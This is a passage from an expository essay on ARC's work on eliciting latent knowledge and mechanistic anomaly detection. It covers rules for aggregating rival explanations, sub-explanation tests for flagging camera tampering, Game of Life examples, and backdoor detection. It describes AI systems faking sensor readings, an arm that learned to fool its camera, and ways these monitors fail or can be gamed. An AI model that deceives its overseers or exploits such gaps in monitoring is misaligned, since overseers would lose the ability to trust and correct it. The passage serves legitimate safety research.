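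The Forum post recommends looking at history. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on. Similarly, researchers could interpret a network throughout its training and note when each representation first appears. If they are about to train it on pictures of cats, they can watch for a part that begins to respond to cats. The post suggests training reporters to imitate interpretability experts, and giving them earlier states of the network and the interpretations made at the time.

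Training history works better as evidence of what a network knows than as part of the definition. Two networks could reach identical weights by different routes and so behave identically on every input, yet a definition that mentioned history might credit them with different knowledge. ARC set aside explanations from training for much the same reason.

### Whether the restrictions leave one explanation

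Even together, these restrictions don't make the explanation unique. Accounts 1 and 2 of the XOR network both use very short mappings, pass every swap, and name neurons that affect the output on ordinary runs. Two neurons with identical weights also give two explanations that differ only in which neuron they mention. These ties aren't a problem for the any-explanation rule, because the facts that one explanation supports never contradict another explanation. The rule requires only compatibility from T, which is a much weaker condition than uniqueness.

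The restrictions don't guarantee compatibility either. The same group of activations can be read as the diamond's presence or as the viewer's belief that it is present. The restrictions can't separate these readings, because the mappings are equally short and the group has the same effects on later layers either way. The group's history doesn't separate them either if the viewer was right on every training input. When a robbery then fools the viewer and the group is active, the any-explanation rule credits the predictor with knowing that the diamond is in the vault.

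## Choosing a rule by the cost of error, and weighing explanations instead of counting them

The two rules look like opposites, but the owner of the diamond can get the same decision from either. Let s be the claim that the diamond is safe, and suppose that the owner clears a plan only if every tied explanation supports s:

clear(x) ⇔ T ≠ ∅ ∧ ∀e ∈ T : S(e, s, x)

The owner blocks all other plans, so

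block(x) ⇔ T = ∅ ∨ ∃e ∈ T : ¬S(e, s, x)

A policy that requires every tied explanation to indicate that the diamond is safe therefore blocks a plan whenever one fails to. A slightly more lenient policy blocks a plan only when at least one explanation indicates that the diamond is gone, so an explanation with no part representing the diamond doesn't block it. The two policies block the same plans if every tied explanation indicates either that the diamond is safe or that it is gone.

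Which rule is cautious depends on how the owner uses the attribution. The every-explanation rule is cautious for a reassurance such as "The predictor knows that the diamond is safe", because it keeps the owner from approving a plan based on only one explanation. For a warning such as "The predictor knows that the diamond is gone", the any-explanation rule is cautious, because the owner can act to stop a theft without waiting for all the explanations to agree.

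But if even one tied explanation has no part for the diamond, a cautious owner who requires them all to agree will block every plan, including one that just keeps the door locked.

### Heeding a lone alarm

Christiano and colleagues recommend a cautious policy of this kind for someone who receives a powerful AI system with little time to prepare. That person would train many different reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reported tampering. A reporter gives answers without explaining how the predictor works, so it isn't an explanation in the sense used here. But the problem is similar, because several reporters fit the training data and disagree about a new case.

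Christiano and colleagues would take a minority of reporters seriously because they guess that a reporter that does well in training and badly afterwards is something like a human simulator. If one reporter gives an alarming answer that no viewer would have given, it is probably not simulating a viewer. This argument fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or simply for differing from the others. Christiano and colleagues would get variety among the reporters by changing the training penalties, the network architectures and the people who label the data.

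The same condition makes sense for explanations. Chen and colleagues found rival circuits in GPT-2 by penalising overlap with the circuits they already had. That is a fair way to show that rivals exist, but it favours circuits just for being different, so an alarm from one of them would be weaker evidence. An alarm from an explanation built to mention a theft would be weaker still.

Suppose each reporter independently has a 30% chance of noticing a given theft and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on a safe plan. Ten reporters together miss the theft 3% of the time and block about 10% of safe plans. A hundred reporters almost never miss it, but they block 63% of safe plans. Real reporters aren't independent, and if all of them are human simulators, none will notice a theft that fools the viewer.

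When the Alignment Research Center later ran a prize contest for solutions, some entrants proposed the opposite, which was to train many reporters and keep those that agree with the rest. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, this can help only if some reporters are already direct translators, and getting even one would achieve most of the goal. If training favours human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favour them too.

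Other entrants hoped to get an honest reporter by training several reporters and showing each a random selection of the predictor's activations. Some selections might contain enough to translate the predictor's state but not enough to simulate a viewer. The Alignment Research Center replied that simulating a viewer may need far fewer activations than translating does, in which case almost any selection that allows translation would also allow simulation.

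### Setting a threshold from the costs

Between "any" and "every" there is a whole range of rules that attribute a fact when enough of the explanations support it. Give each tied explanation a positive weight a(e), with the weights adding up to 1, and let w be the total weight of the explanations that support p:

w(p, x) = Σ a(e), summed over every e in T for which S(e, p, x) holds

The any-explanation rule attributes p when w is above 0, and the every-explanation rule when w is 1.

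The costs of the two possible mistakes determine where to put the threshold. Let p be the claim that the diamond is gone, and suppose for now that w is the probability that this is true. Clearing a plan that loses the diamond costs 99, and blocking a safe plan costs 1. The expected cost of clearing is then 99w and the expected cost of blocking is 1 − w, so the owner should block the plan when

99w > 1 − w, which means w > 1/100

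In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Majority rule, with its threshold of one half, is right only when both mistakes are equally bad.

When fewer than 100 explanations are weighted equally, each has more than 1% of the weight, so the 1% threshold gives the same result as the any-explanation rule. Méloux and colleagues found 45,543 circuit interpretations for one XOR network. If those were weighted equally, at least 456 would have to support a fact for it to pass the threshold.

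An explanation that doesn't mention the diamond gives no assurance that the diamond is safe. Suppose that explanations with 0.5% of the weight support a theft and the rest don't mention the diamond. If 2% of similar plans lose the diamond anyway, the overall risk is about 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.02, or 2.5%. That is above the 1% threshold, so the owner should block the plan even though w is only 0.5%.

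The owner can use the threshold to decide what to do, but it makes a poor definition of knowledge. If the diamond lost most of its value and a miss cost only 9, the threshold would rise to 10%. A predictor with w at 5% would then stop "knowing" about the theft, although nothing inside it had changed. Some philosophers hold that what people know depends on what is at stake for them, but here the predictor's supposed knowledge would depend on what is at stake for the owner. It seems better to report w and leave the costs to whoever makes the decision.

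### Where the weights come from

The calculation treats w as a probability, so the weights have to measure how likely each explanation is to be right. Equal weights don't do this, because an explanation gets more total weight when it is listed in several versions. If T consists of e₁ and nine versions of e₂ that differ only in notation, e₁ has 10% of the weight. Merging the nine versions into one raises e₁'s weight to 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about the predictor.

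Another option is to weight explanations by description length, commonly by halving the weight for every extra bit. An explanation that is d bits longer than another then gets 2⁻ᵈ times the other's weight. If there are only two explanations and the one that supports the theft is 6 bits longer, it has 1/65 of the total weight, which is above the 1% threshold. If it is 7 bits longer, it has 1/129, which is below the threshold. A one-bit difference can therefore change whether the owner blocks the plan, and a change of description language can easily add or remove a bit.

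Any weighting of this kind also assumes that only one of the explanations can be right. Accounts 1 and 2 of the hand-built XOR network are both right, but only account 1 mentions both bits being on. Giving each account half the weight would imply a 50% chance that the network represents this fact, even though the wiring shows that it does. Compatible accounts should be merged before they are weighted.

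Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to let evidence set the weights, which they apply to reporters. People expect certain relationships to hold, for example that a diamond in the room now will probably still be there in a minute. A reporter's answers may respect these expectations, and one can ask why they do. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are modelling the same reality and that the reporter correctly matches up the parts of their models. Let r be the reason one finds for the reporter's consistency. The likelihood ratio is

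L = P(r | H) / P(r | a random reporter)

and by Bayes' rule, the odds on H after finding r are L times the odds before. H becomes likely when L is larger than H was initially improbable.

Suppose the odds on H start at one to a million, and the reporter meets 30 separate expectations, each of which a random reporter would meet half the time. If H would guarantee all 30, L is 2³⁰, or about a billion, and the odds become roughly a thousand to one in favour. But suppose someone then looks inside the reporter and finds that it searches for whatever answers will meet the expectations, as a human simulator does. It would have met all 30 whether or not H was true, so L is about 1 and the odds stay at one to a million. Christiano and colleagues describe the reporter's consistency in such a case as "explained away". They admit they can't yet say what a reason is, and until someone can, nobody can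 calculate either probability.

Something similar may be easier to do with explanations, because networks with random weights show how often an explanation fits by accident. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect non-linear fits on untrained language models, so such a fit is about as likely whether or not the model uses the algorithm, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A good linear fit is better evidence, because their largest model showed one only after training. But if two explanations predict the same evidence, as when a group of activations could represent either the diamond or the viewer's belief, the likelihood ratio can't favor either one.

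### When the majority contradicts itself

Reasonable weights don't solve every problem with a threshold. Let p be the claim that a robber entered the vault and q the claim that the camera was showing a recording, and give three explanations equal weight:

| Explanation | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₇ | supports | supports | supports |
| e₈ | supports | denies | denies |
| e₉ | denies | supports | denies |
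| Majority | supports | supports | denies |

By majority rule, the predictor knows that a robber entered and that the camera was showing a recording, but also that these two things didn't both happen. An owner who asks about each separately will conclude that both happened, while one who asks whether both happened will get the answer that they didn't. Theorists of collective decisions call this the discursive dilemma.

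A higher threshold helps up to a point. If k facts each have at least a share t of the weight, then the share that supports all of them together is at least

1 − k(1 − t)

If two facts each have 99% support, explanations that support both carry at least 98% of the weight. But if each of a hundred equally weighted explanations denies a different one of a hundred facts and supports the other 99, then every fact has 99% support and no explanation supports all hundred. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox (1961) has the same form. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99% likely to lose, yet they can't all lose.

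The contradiction comes from turning shares into yes-or-no verdicts and then reasoning from the verdicts. An owner worried about a robber behind a recording should work out the share for that combination directly. In the table, that share is one third, far above the 1% threshold.

### Reporting a range

When nobody can defend a choice of weights, one can report the lowest and highest values among the tied explanations. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, do this for a related problem in statistics. Many different models may predict the same data almost equally well, while one relies heavily on a variable that another ignores. They choose a reference model and collect all models of a given type whose average error, or loss, is at most ε higher. A model's reliance on a variable is

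MR(f) = loss of f with the variable scrambled / loss of f normally

A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means scrambling the variable doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the collection.

They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Its workings are secret, but the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. Fisher and colleagues built models that predict the scores of 3,373 of these defendants, and set ε at about 10% of the loss:

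| Variables | Reliance of the reference model | Range across all good models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Race and sex hardly matter in the reference model, but an equally acceptable model relies on them much more. Even so, the two ranges don't overlap, so in this sample every good model relies more on age and criminal record than on race and sex. Allowing for sampling error widens the ranges to 1.00–1.73 for race and sex and 1.62–3.96 for age and criminal record. These overlap, so the gap may not hold beyond this sample. Applying the ranges to COMPAS itself also requires assuming that at least one of the good models relies on each group of variables as much as COMPAS does.

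Fisher and colleagues use a range across different models of the same data, but a range across tied explanations of a single network works the same way. We can give a fact the value 1 under each explanation that supports it and 0 under the others. The lowest value is 1 exactly when the network knows the fact under the every-explanation rule, and the highest is 1 exactly when it knows the fact under the any-explanation rule. A range from 0 to 1 therefore means that the two rules disagree, which we could not tell from either verdict alone.

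Ranges are more informative when the explanations give probabilities. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values. Suppose the owner's rule is to block any plan with more than a 1% chance of losing the diamond. If the tied explanations put that chance between 2% and 30%, the owner should block the plan however the explanations are weighted. The weights matter only if the threshold falls within the range, as it would if the range were 0.1% to 30%.

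### The cost of checking

All of these rules require establishing what the tied explanations have in common or how they differ. Logicians have studied how hard this is for abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sailor who arrives for the usual race and finds nobody there. He knows that on a Wednesday either calm or a storm would cancel the race, and that it rains on Wednesdays. An explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with this knowledge and, together with it, implies that there is no race. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is also an explanation.

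The two minimal explanations are Wednesday with calm and Wednesday with a storm. Wednesday is in both, calm and storm are each in only one, and rain is in neither. If explanations didn't have to be minimal, one could add rain to either, and it would count as part of some explanation despite explaining nothing. The any-explanation rule has the same weakness when it accepts algorithms padded with an irrelevant fact.

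In 1995, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed that when the background knowledge can be any formula of propositional logic, deciding whether a hypothesis belongs to some minimal explanation, or to all of them, is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Complexity theorists believe such problems are harder than those in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. The difficulty arises because one may have to search through exponentially many sets of hypotheses and, for each set, check that the observation holds in every situation consistent with it. Schmidt and colleagues consider these problems hard but still within reach of modern solvers.

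With simpler background knowledge, checking whether a hypothesis is in all minimal explanations can be much easier than checking whether it is in some. Suppose every rule has the form "if these things hold, then so does that one". A hypothesis is in every minimal explanation if the remaining hypotheses can't explain the observation, which is quick to check. Checking whether it is in at least one requires finding a minimal explanation that needs it, which is NP-hard.

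Weighted shares are likely to take more computation than either test, because counting or listing all the explanations takes an enormous amount. Schmidt and colleagues therefore study facets, which are hypotheses that belong to some minimal explanations but not to all, such as the calm and the storm. They find that identifying a facet is often not much harder than deciding whether any explanation exists. If the same were true of neural networks, researchers could learn which facts the tied explanations disagree about without listing every explanation. But these results are about the worst case for logical formulas, and explanations of networks are harder to define. Even model class reliance, which needs only the two ends of a range, was in 2018 still an open problem to calculate for neural networks, according to Fisher and colleagues.

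## Comparing new cases with one fixed explanation

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only the reference explanation r, so it avoids the search for tied explanations. However, a test that checks only whether r captures each new instance of the behaviour can miss a robbery. Camera tampering may be rare but possible on the trusted inputs, and a thorough explanation would then include it among the reasons why the diamond looks safe. If a robber later tampered with the cameras, r would capture the footage and the test would pass it.

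In 2022, ARC proposed a procedure that deals with this by testing parts of r as well as the whole.

### Leaving out rare mechanisms

1. Collect trusted inputs on which the predictor often shows the behaviour, such as footage in which the diamond looks safe, and find an explanation r of it.
2. Choose a constant ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour that tampering and other bad mechanisms could account for on those inputs.
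3. Call a sub-explanation of r plausibly good if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted inputs.
4. When a new input shows the behaviour, look for a plausibly good sub-explanation that fails to capture it. If there is one, flag the input.

In symbols,

F(x) ⇔ B(x) ∧ ∃r′ ⊆ r [ share(r′) ≥ 1 − ε ∧ ¬C(r′, x) ]

As before, B(x) means that the predictor shows the familiar behaviour on x, and C(r′, x) means that r′ captures that behaviour. The new term, share(r′), is the fraction of the behaviour on trusted inputs that r′ explains.

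The test doesn't require knowing which mechanisms are bad. If the bad ones together account for less than ε, the good ones account for more than 1 − ε, so the collection of all the good mechanisms is plausibly good. This collection therefore captures every input that the test passes. The test also flags any input whose mechanism is missing from r, because no part of r captures it.

Suppose that r contains three mechanisms for safe-looking footage, and that exactly one of them is at work each time. With probability 0.90, nobody tries to steal the diamond. With probability 0.0995, a robber tries and the guards stop him. With probability 0.0005, someone tampers with the cameras. The people who prepared the trusted inputs are confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.1% of them, so they set ε = 0.001. A sub-explanation then has to explain at least 0.999 of the behaviour:

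| Mechanisms kept | Share explained | Plausibly good? |
|---|---:|---|
| No attempt, guards, tampering | 1.0000 | yes |
| No attempt, guards | 0.9995 | yes |
| No attempt, tampering | 0.9005 | no |
| Guards, tampering | 0.1000 | no |

A single mechanism explains at most 0.90, so nothing else qualifies. If the guards stop a robber on a new input, both qualifying sub-explanations capture the footage and the input passes the test. If someone tampers with the cameras, the sub-explanation that omits tampering doesn't capture the footage, so the test flags the input. Mark Xu explained to Filan that the warning sign is a mechanism whose removal loses perhaps a thousandth of the explanation in training but all of it on the new input.

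These verdicts depend on ε. If it were below 0.0005, only the full explanation would qualify, and tampering would pass. If it were 0.0995 or more, one could leave out the guards, and the test would flag every robbery they prevented. In general, when the mechanisms never overlap and their probabilities add up to 1, one can leave out mechanism k exactly when

pₖ ≤ ε

The test then amounts to flagging any input whose mechanism is rare enough.

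The test also raises false alarms when good mechanisms are rare. ARC imagines setting ε to one in a billion when a billion equally important kinds of object permanence explain why the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. An explanation can leave out any single kind, so the test can't distinguish that kind from tampering and flags ordinary footage. ARC considers such false alarms manageable. One remedy is to lower ε, but it has to stay above the share of bad mechanisms, so this requires cleaner trusted inputs. Another is to have the AI system propose plans that rely on each mechanism about as often as it normally occurs.

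Xu was optimistic about new inputs that come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. He suggested that with a million clean samples, one could flag every mechanism absent from them and raise a false alarm on only about one input in a million. This assumes that there are few rare mechanisms. If there were a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, a million samples would include at most 0.1% of them, and the test would flag at least 99.9% of harmless inputs.

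Real mechanisms also overlap, and several may contribute to the same output. ARC's procedure therefore measures the smallest fraction of the effect on the new input that any plausibly good sub-explanation explains, instead of giving a yes or no. If ordinary mechanisms produced 70% of the effect and tampering produced 30%, the result could be as low as 0.7, and someone would have to decide whether that was low enough to block the plan.

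### Gliders and acorns

ARC illustrates the idea with an example from the Game of Life, using invented figures. Sensors A and B lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it reaches B 100 steps after A. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. B fires 100 steps after A on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times the 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% expected if the sensors were independent.

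The scientists in the example see only the sensor readings and don't know what a glider is made of. They train a model to generate realistic readings. Internally, the model fills a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs what the two sensors would report.

A crude explanation of this model treats every cell as independent. This gives an estimate that 5% of cells are alive after one step and about 0.75% after two, and it implies that the sensors are also independent of each other. A better explanation adds that the starting grid contains the five cells of a glider with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, that the glider's path is probably clear, and that the glider then passes both sensors. It predicts double firings on about 0.004% of steps, which is less than half the actual rate but 40 times the rate expected under independence.

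A more thorough explanation would include other causes of double firings. In ARC's illustration, gliders cause them on 0.004% of steps, coincidences on 0.0001%, and acorns on 0.000001%. An acorn is a small pattern that expands for a long time, and ARC isn't sure that one could set off both sensors at the right moments. If the scientists asked only whether this explanation captured a new double firing, one caused by a coincidence or an acorn would pass, just as one caused by a glider would. They couldn't simply remove the acorns from the explanation, because it is a long series of deductions about the model, with no part labeled "acorn".

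The scientists can exclude coincidences by explaining the correlation between the sensors instead of the double firings, since coincidences contribute nothing to the correlation. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for 0.01%, and the scientists require a sub-explanation to account for at least 99.9%, which corresponds to an ε of 0.001. A sub-explanation without acorns still accounts for 99.99%, so the test flags a double firing caused by an acorn. One without gliders accounts for only 0.01%, so a double firing caused by a glider passes. If the threshold were 99.995%, the scientists couldn't leave out acorns, and double firings caused by acorns would pass too.

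The test is strict about what counts as a glider. If one glider passes A and a different one passes B, it flags the double firing. It probably also flags a glider that hits debris, starts to fall apart, and recovers after hitting a second piece. Such recoveries would count as normal only if they were common enough in training to exceed the threshold.

### The simplest argument or any argument that fails

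ARC considered two ways to exclude the acorns. The scientists could take the simplest argument that explains 99.9% of the correlation and hope that it ignores unusual cases. Or they could search for any argument that explains 99.9% of the correlation but doesn't capture the new double firing, and become suspicious if they find one.

ARC moved away from using the simplest argument because it might not always work. For example, an argument that some pattern spreads from one sensor to the other might be shorter than one that describes gliders in particular, but it would also cover acorns. Two equally simple arguments might also differ on whether they cover the new case, so this approach works only if tied arguments give the same result.

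Searching for an argument that fails to capture the new case avoids this problem. Even if the simplest argument includes acorns, another that leaves them out is enough to flag the case. A double firing counts as normal only if every sufficiently good argument captures it, which in effect applies the every-explanation rule to the claim that nothing unusual is going on. This fits Christiano's reply to Kumar, which was about every small heuristic argument rather than the best one.

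### Why allowing every argument flags everything

Unfortunately, someone can always construct an argument that leaves out the new case. Suppose an ordinary glider has just set off both sensors. Pick four cells far from its path that happened to be alive in the starting grid. Each cell starts alive with a probability of 10%, so all four do in only 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, of the model's runs. Now divide the glider argument into two special cases:

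- Sometimes these four cells all start alive, and a glider travels from A to B.
- Sometimes these four cells don't all start alive, and a glider travels from A to B.

The four cells have no effect on gliders, so an argument covering only the case where they don't all start alive explains 99.99% of what the whole glider argument explained. That is above the 99.9% threshold, but the narrower argument doesn't apply to the new run, so the search would flag this glider. Any large grid has four suitable cells, so the search would flag every other glider too. Similarly, one could argue that the diamond in the vault stays in place on every day except today.

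The contrived argument is logically valid. As ARC points out, one can prove that Y is common by proving that X is common and that X implies Y, even if the proof that X implies Y never uses X. Here, X is the claim that the four cells don't all start alive.

Requiring the simplest argument would exclude the pointless condition, but ARC had already moved away from relying on simplicity. It suggests two other solutions. One is to change what it means for an argument to capture a case. The reasoning about the glider's journey doesn't depend on the four cells, so the argument could count as capturing the new run even though its stated condition is false. This would require a way to tell which assumptions an argument actually uses.

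The other solution is to fix a single argument for the training behaviour and consider only its parts. The original glider argument doesn't mention the four distant cells, so leaving out parts of it should never produce an argument that is limited to runs where those cells don't all start alive. The difference is in what the search covers:

any argument: ∃e [ share(e) ≥ 1 − ε ∧ ¬C(e, x) ]

parts of r: ∃r′ ⊆ r [ share(r′) ≥ 1 − ε ∧ ¬C(r′, x) ]

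This is the reason to fix a reference explanation. Researchers have to choose it before they see the new input, so that nobody can tailor it to exclude that input. It doesn't have to be the only good explanation, or even the best one.

The solution also depends on what the parts of r are like. ARC says that choosing among them has to resemble picking terms out of a sum rather than training a classifier that can call any case good or bad. If it resembled the latter, one could always find a plausibly good sub-explanation to suit the case at hand. If r were just a list of a million trusted inputs with the predictor's output on each, no new input would be on the list, so the test would again flag everything. The glider would also be flagged if r already divided its argument according to the state of those four cells. ARC hopes that good explanations don't have such parts but has not proved it,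 so the choice of r matters even though r needn't be unique.

### When something new is harmless

A more serious problem, even with a well-chosen reference explanation, is that good things can happen for new reasons. In the reference explanation, gliders form by chance in the starting grid, so the test flags a glider that comes from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. ARC concedes that this gives the scientists an anomaly detector instead of the glider detector they wanted. Likewise, if nobody tried to steal the diamond on the trusted inputs, the test would flag the first successful defence just as it would flag tampering.

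ARC's proposed remedy uses two sensors that respond to the same thing, such as a camera pointed at the diamond and a pressure plate underneath it. In Xu's version, the diamond is present half the time, and each sensor is on half the time. Both are on together half the time, because the diamond sets off both, whereas independent sensors would both be on only a quarter of the time. Random noise occasionally sets off one sensor, but hardly ever both at once. A sub-explanation can therefore leave out simultaneous noise and still explain 99.9% of the pattern, but it can't leave out the fact that a diamond sets off both sensors.

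The modified test also requires a sub-explanation to explain, on the new input, why the camera shows a diamond and, separately, why the plate registers its weight. The test flags the input if some plausibly good sub-explanation does both without explaining why the two sensors are on together.

Xu illustrated this with five levers that cost $1 each to flip. The first three together build a wall that keeps a robber out, the fourth switches on one sensor, and the fifth switches on the other. Faking both readings costs $2 and building the wall costs $3, so a system looking for the cheapest plan will fake the readings.

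If the plan is to build the wall, only the diamond's presence can explain either sensor reading. A diamond's effect on both sensors was too common in training to leave out, so any permitted sub-explanation also explains why both are on. The plan passes the test, even though nobody had built such a wall before. If the plan is to fake the readings, a sub-explanation can explain each sensor by its own lever and leave out the combination of the two levers, which hardly ever occurred in training. The test therefore flags this plan.

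Filan raised a harder case, in which a capable system wants both sensors to show a diamond. Its intention is then a common cause of both readings, just as a real diamond would be. Xu replied that an explanation has to be more detailed, because wanting a result doesn't produce it, and the system still has to manipulate each sensor separately. He said he found this part confusing. ARC was also unsure what it means to explain a correlation on a single input, and in 2022 it had mostly set the idea aside until it understood explanations better.

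### The programme by 2026

In a 2023 interview with Filan, Xu thought that the work on anomaly detection would most likely achieve nothing. If it did succeed, he expected it to handle unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. An ARC researcher later commented on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that false positives in anomaly detection were among the objections that worried him most.

By 2026, anomaly detection had become an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's plan. The center's research overview from that year lists it last of five ingredients and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher who wrote the overview can't say how it would work, though some colleagues remain optimistic. If it did work, it would solve the problems of systems that behave well only during training and systems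 that earn a high score in ways their designers didn't intend.

ARC now concentrates on finding explanations. Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, still believes that explanations could be used to train systems based on why their results look good. But *Returning to ARC* says that ARC has spent little time on this use recently, because finding any explanation at all will probably be the main obstacle. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

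The change is visible in how ARC uses cumulant propagation, the method Wu and colleagues used for their estimates for random networks. In 2022, this was the kind of explanation for which ARC was most confident that one could test whether it captured a particular case. ARC now uses it to estimate averages over all inputs, and its advantage over random sampling grows as the events become rarer. These estimates could help developers predict how often a system will do something disastrous and train it to do so less often, but the diamond's owner couldn't use them to determine whether today's footage is genuine.

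Researchers outside ARC have continued to work on detection, mostly using backdoors. A network with a backdoor gives an answer chosen by an attacker when the input contains a hidden trigger, and behaves normally on other inputs. ARC recommended this test in 2022 because the normal and abnormal mechanisms are clearly different and it is easy to check whether a detector works.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare a new input with trusted ones without using a formal explanation. They make many small changes to a network's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. For the new input, they measure the loss against the network's original answer because the correct one may be unknown. If the new input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together. A backdoor has to leave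 normal performance intact, so it should depend mostly on aspects of the weights that hardly affect the trusted inputs.

On image classifiers, the method's score averaged 0.93 across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, against 0.83 for the next best method. The score rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy. On language models, a backdoored input looked more anomalous than a normal one at least 98% of the time, even when attackers had disguised the network's activations to avoid detection.

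The trusted inputs play the role of r here, so there are no rival explanations to choose between, although someone still has to choose the inputs. The method doesn't solve the glider gun problem either. In early tests, Keenan and colleagues found that it also picked out images that differed from the trusted ones but involved no backdoor.

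## Checking whether the verdict depends on which explanation was fixed

Fixing a reference explanation seems to make uniqueness unnecessary. Once researchers have chosen r and ε, the procedure gives a definite verdict on every new input, however many rival explanations there are. The trusted inputs, not a ranking of explanations, determine what counts as normal, and people can choose those inputs by checking what actually happened. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a yellow ball, but that learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. Someone standing beside the arm could collect runs in which it really held the ball, and wouldn't need to decide which explanation of the network was best.

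Each reference gives a definite verdict, but the verdicts may differ. To find out how much the choice matters, we can change the reference while keeping the network, the trusted inputs and ε the same.

### Three references for the same footage

In the earlier example with three mechanisms, the probabilities were 0.90 for no attempt at theft, 0.0995 for a robber stopped by the guards and 0.0005 for tampering. With ε at 0.001, the test flagged only tampering.

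Suppose the vault has 200 guards who are equally likely to make the arrest, and another reference lists each guard's arrests as a separate mechanism. Each mechanism has a probability of 0.0995 / 200 = 0.0004975. A sub-explanation can leave out any one of them, so the test flags every robbery that the guards stop. One could also merge the guards and the tampering into a single mechanism, "a robber comes and the footage still shows the diamond". This mechanism has a probability of 0.1, far too high for a sub-explanation to leave it out, so the test does not flag tampering.

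| Reference | Trusted footage explained | Nobody tries | Guards stop a robber | Tampering |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Three mechanisms | 100% | passes | passes | flagged |
| Guards split into 200 | 100% | passes | flagged | flagged |
| Guards and tampering merged | 100% | passes | passes | passes |

On new footage like the trusted footage, the original reference would flag 0.05% of cases, the split one 10% and the merged one none. All three fit the trusted footage perfectly, so we can't choose between them by fit.

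The change is also abrupt. With 99 guards, each guard's arrests would have a probability just above 0.001 and would pass. Adding one more guard would bring the probability just below 0.001, and the test would flag every arrest, although one extra guard shouldn't make them all anomalies.

This test needs more than a best explanation that is unique up to translation, which was enough for defining what a network knows. One reference might treat an arrest as a single mechanism and record which of the 200 guards made it, while another lists 200 mechanisms. Every claim in one has a counterpart in the other, so they support the same facts on every input, but the test flags arrests under only one of them. The verdict therefore depends on how researchers divide an explanation into parts.

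### Agreement among references

The test already considers every plausibly good sub-explanation of r. To remove the dependence on r as well, one could consider every acceptable reference. Let R be the set of acceptable references, and let F_r(x) mean that the test flags x when r is the reference. Two verdicts don't depend on the choice:

normal whatever the reference: ∀r ∈ R : ¬F_r(x)

anomalous whatever the reference: ∀r ∈ R : F_r(x)

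This applies the every-explanation rule to the claim that nothing unusual happened and to its negation. Any other input gets no agreed verdict. The three references in the table give the same verdict only on footage in which nobody tries to steal the diamond. Even that agreement disappears if someone splits the quiet footage into 900 equal parts, for example by time of day, because each part then has a probability of 0.001 and a sub-explanation can leave it out. But a reference with one all-inclusive mechanism passes every input. So if R contains every way of dividing the footage, no input gets an agreed verdict.

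Christiano left this option open in a reply to Kumar in the comments on ARC's post. He wrote that the approach should be robust over all subsets of one explanation, or perhaps over all explanations if that is possible without introducing false positives. The 900-way split shows how easily false positives arise.

The alternative is to say which divisions are acceptable. When exactly one mechanism is at work each time, the test gives the right verdict on every input under these conditions:

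- No part combines harmless and bad mechanisms.
- Every harmless part has a probability above ε.
- Every bad part has a probability of at most ε.

Many references meet these conditions. For example, one could divide the arrests into any number of equal parts from 1 to 99, as long as tampering stays separate. The test therefore doesn't require the reference or the division to be unique, but the division must keep harmless mechanisms separate from bad ones.

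The original argument that the test catches tampering relied on this boundary, because it assumed that the harmless mechanisms together form a plausibly good sub-explanation. The merged reference has none, because leaving out the tampering means leaving out the guards too, and the remainder explains only 90% of the footage. Unfortunately, checking whether a part combines harmless and bad mechanisms seems to require recognising the bad ones, and the test was attractive because nobody had to do that.

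The same issue comes up in ARC's example where a billion equally important kinds of object permanence cause false alarms. Both remedies, a smaller ε and a wider variety of plans, leave the number of mechanisms at a billion. Another explanation of the same network might instead use a thousand families of mechanisms, each responsible for a thousandth of the footage, and ordinary footage would then pass without either remedy. But if one family also included a rare kind of tampering, that family's share of the footage would hardly change, so the tampering would pass too.

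### When are two mechanisms really distinct?

In another comment on the post, Christiano considered an argument that treats two cases separately to show that a circuit often outputs 1. He asked whether there is always either an efficient way to tell the cases apart or a better argument that unifies them and so shows that they were never separate mechanisms.

This suggests a way to choose the division. A single argument about what trained guards do when they see a robber covers all 200 guards, so their arrests should count as one mechanism. No obvious argument of similar simplicity covers both an arrest and a hacked camera, so those should stay separate. The original reference, with three mechanisms, would then be the right one.

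Number theory shows how this criterion could go wrong. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. One picks a smaller number a at random, and n passes if

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

which means that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. A few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Between 2 and 10,000, the numbers that always pass are 1,229 primes and 7 Carmichael numbers.

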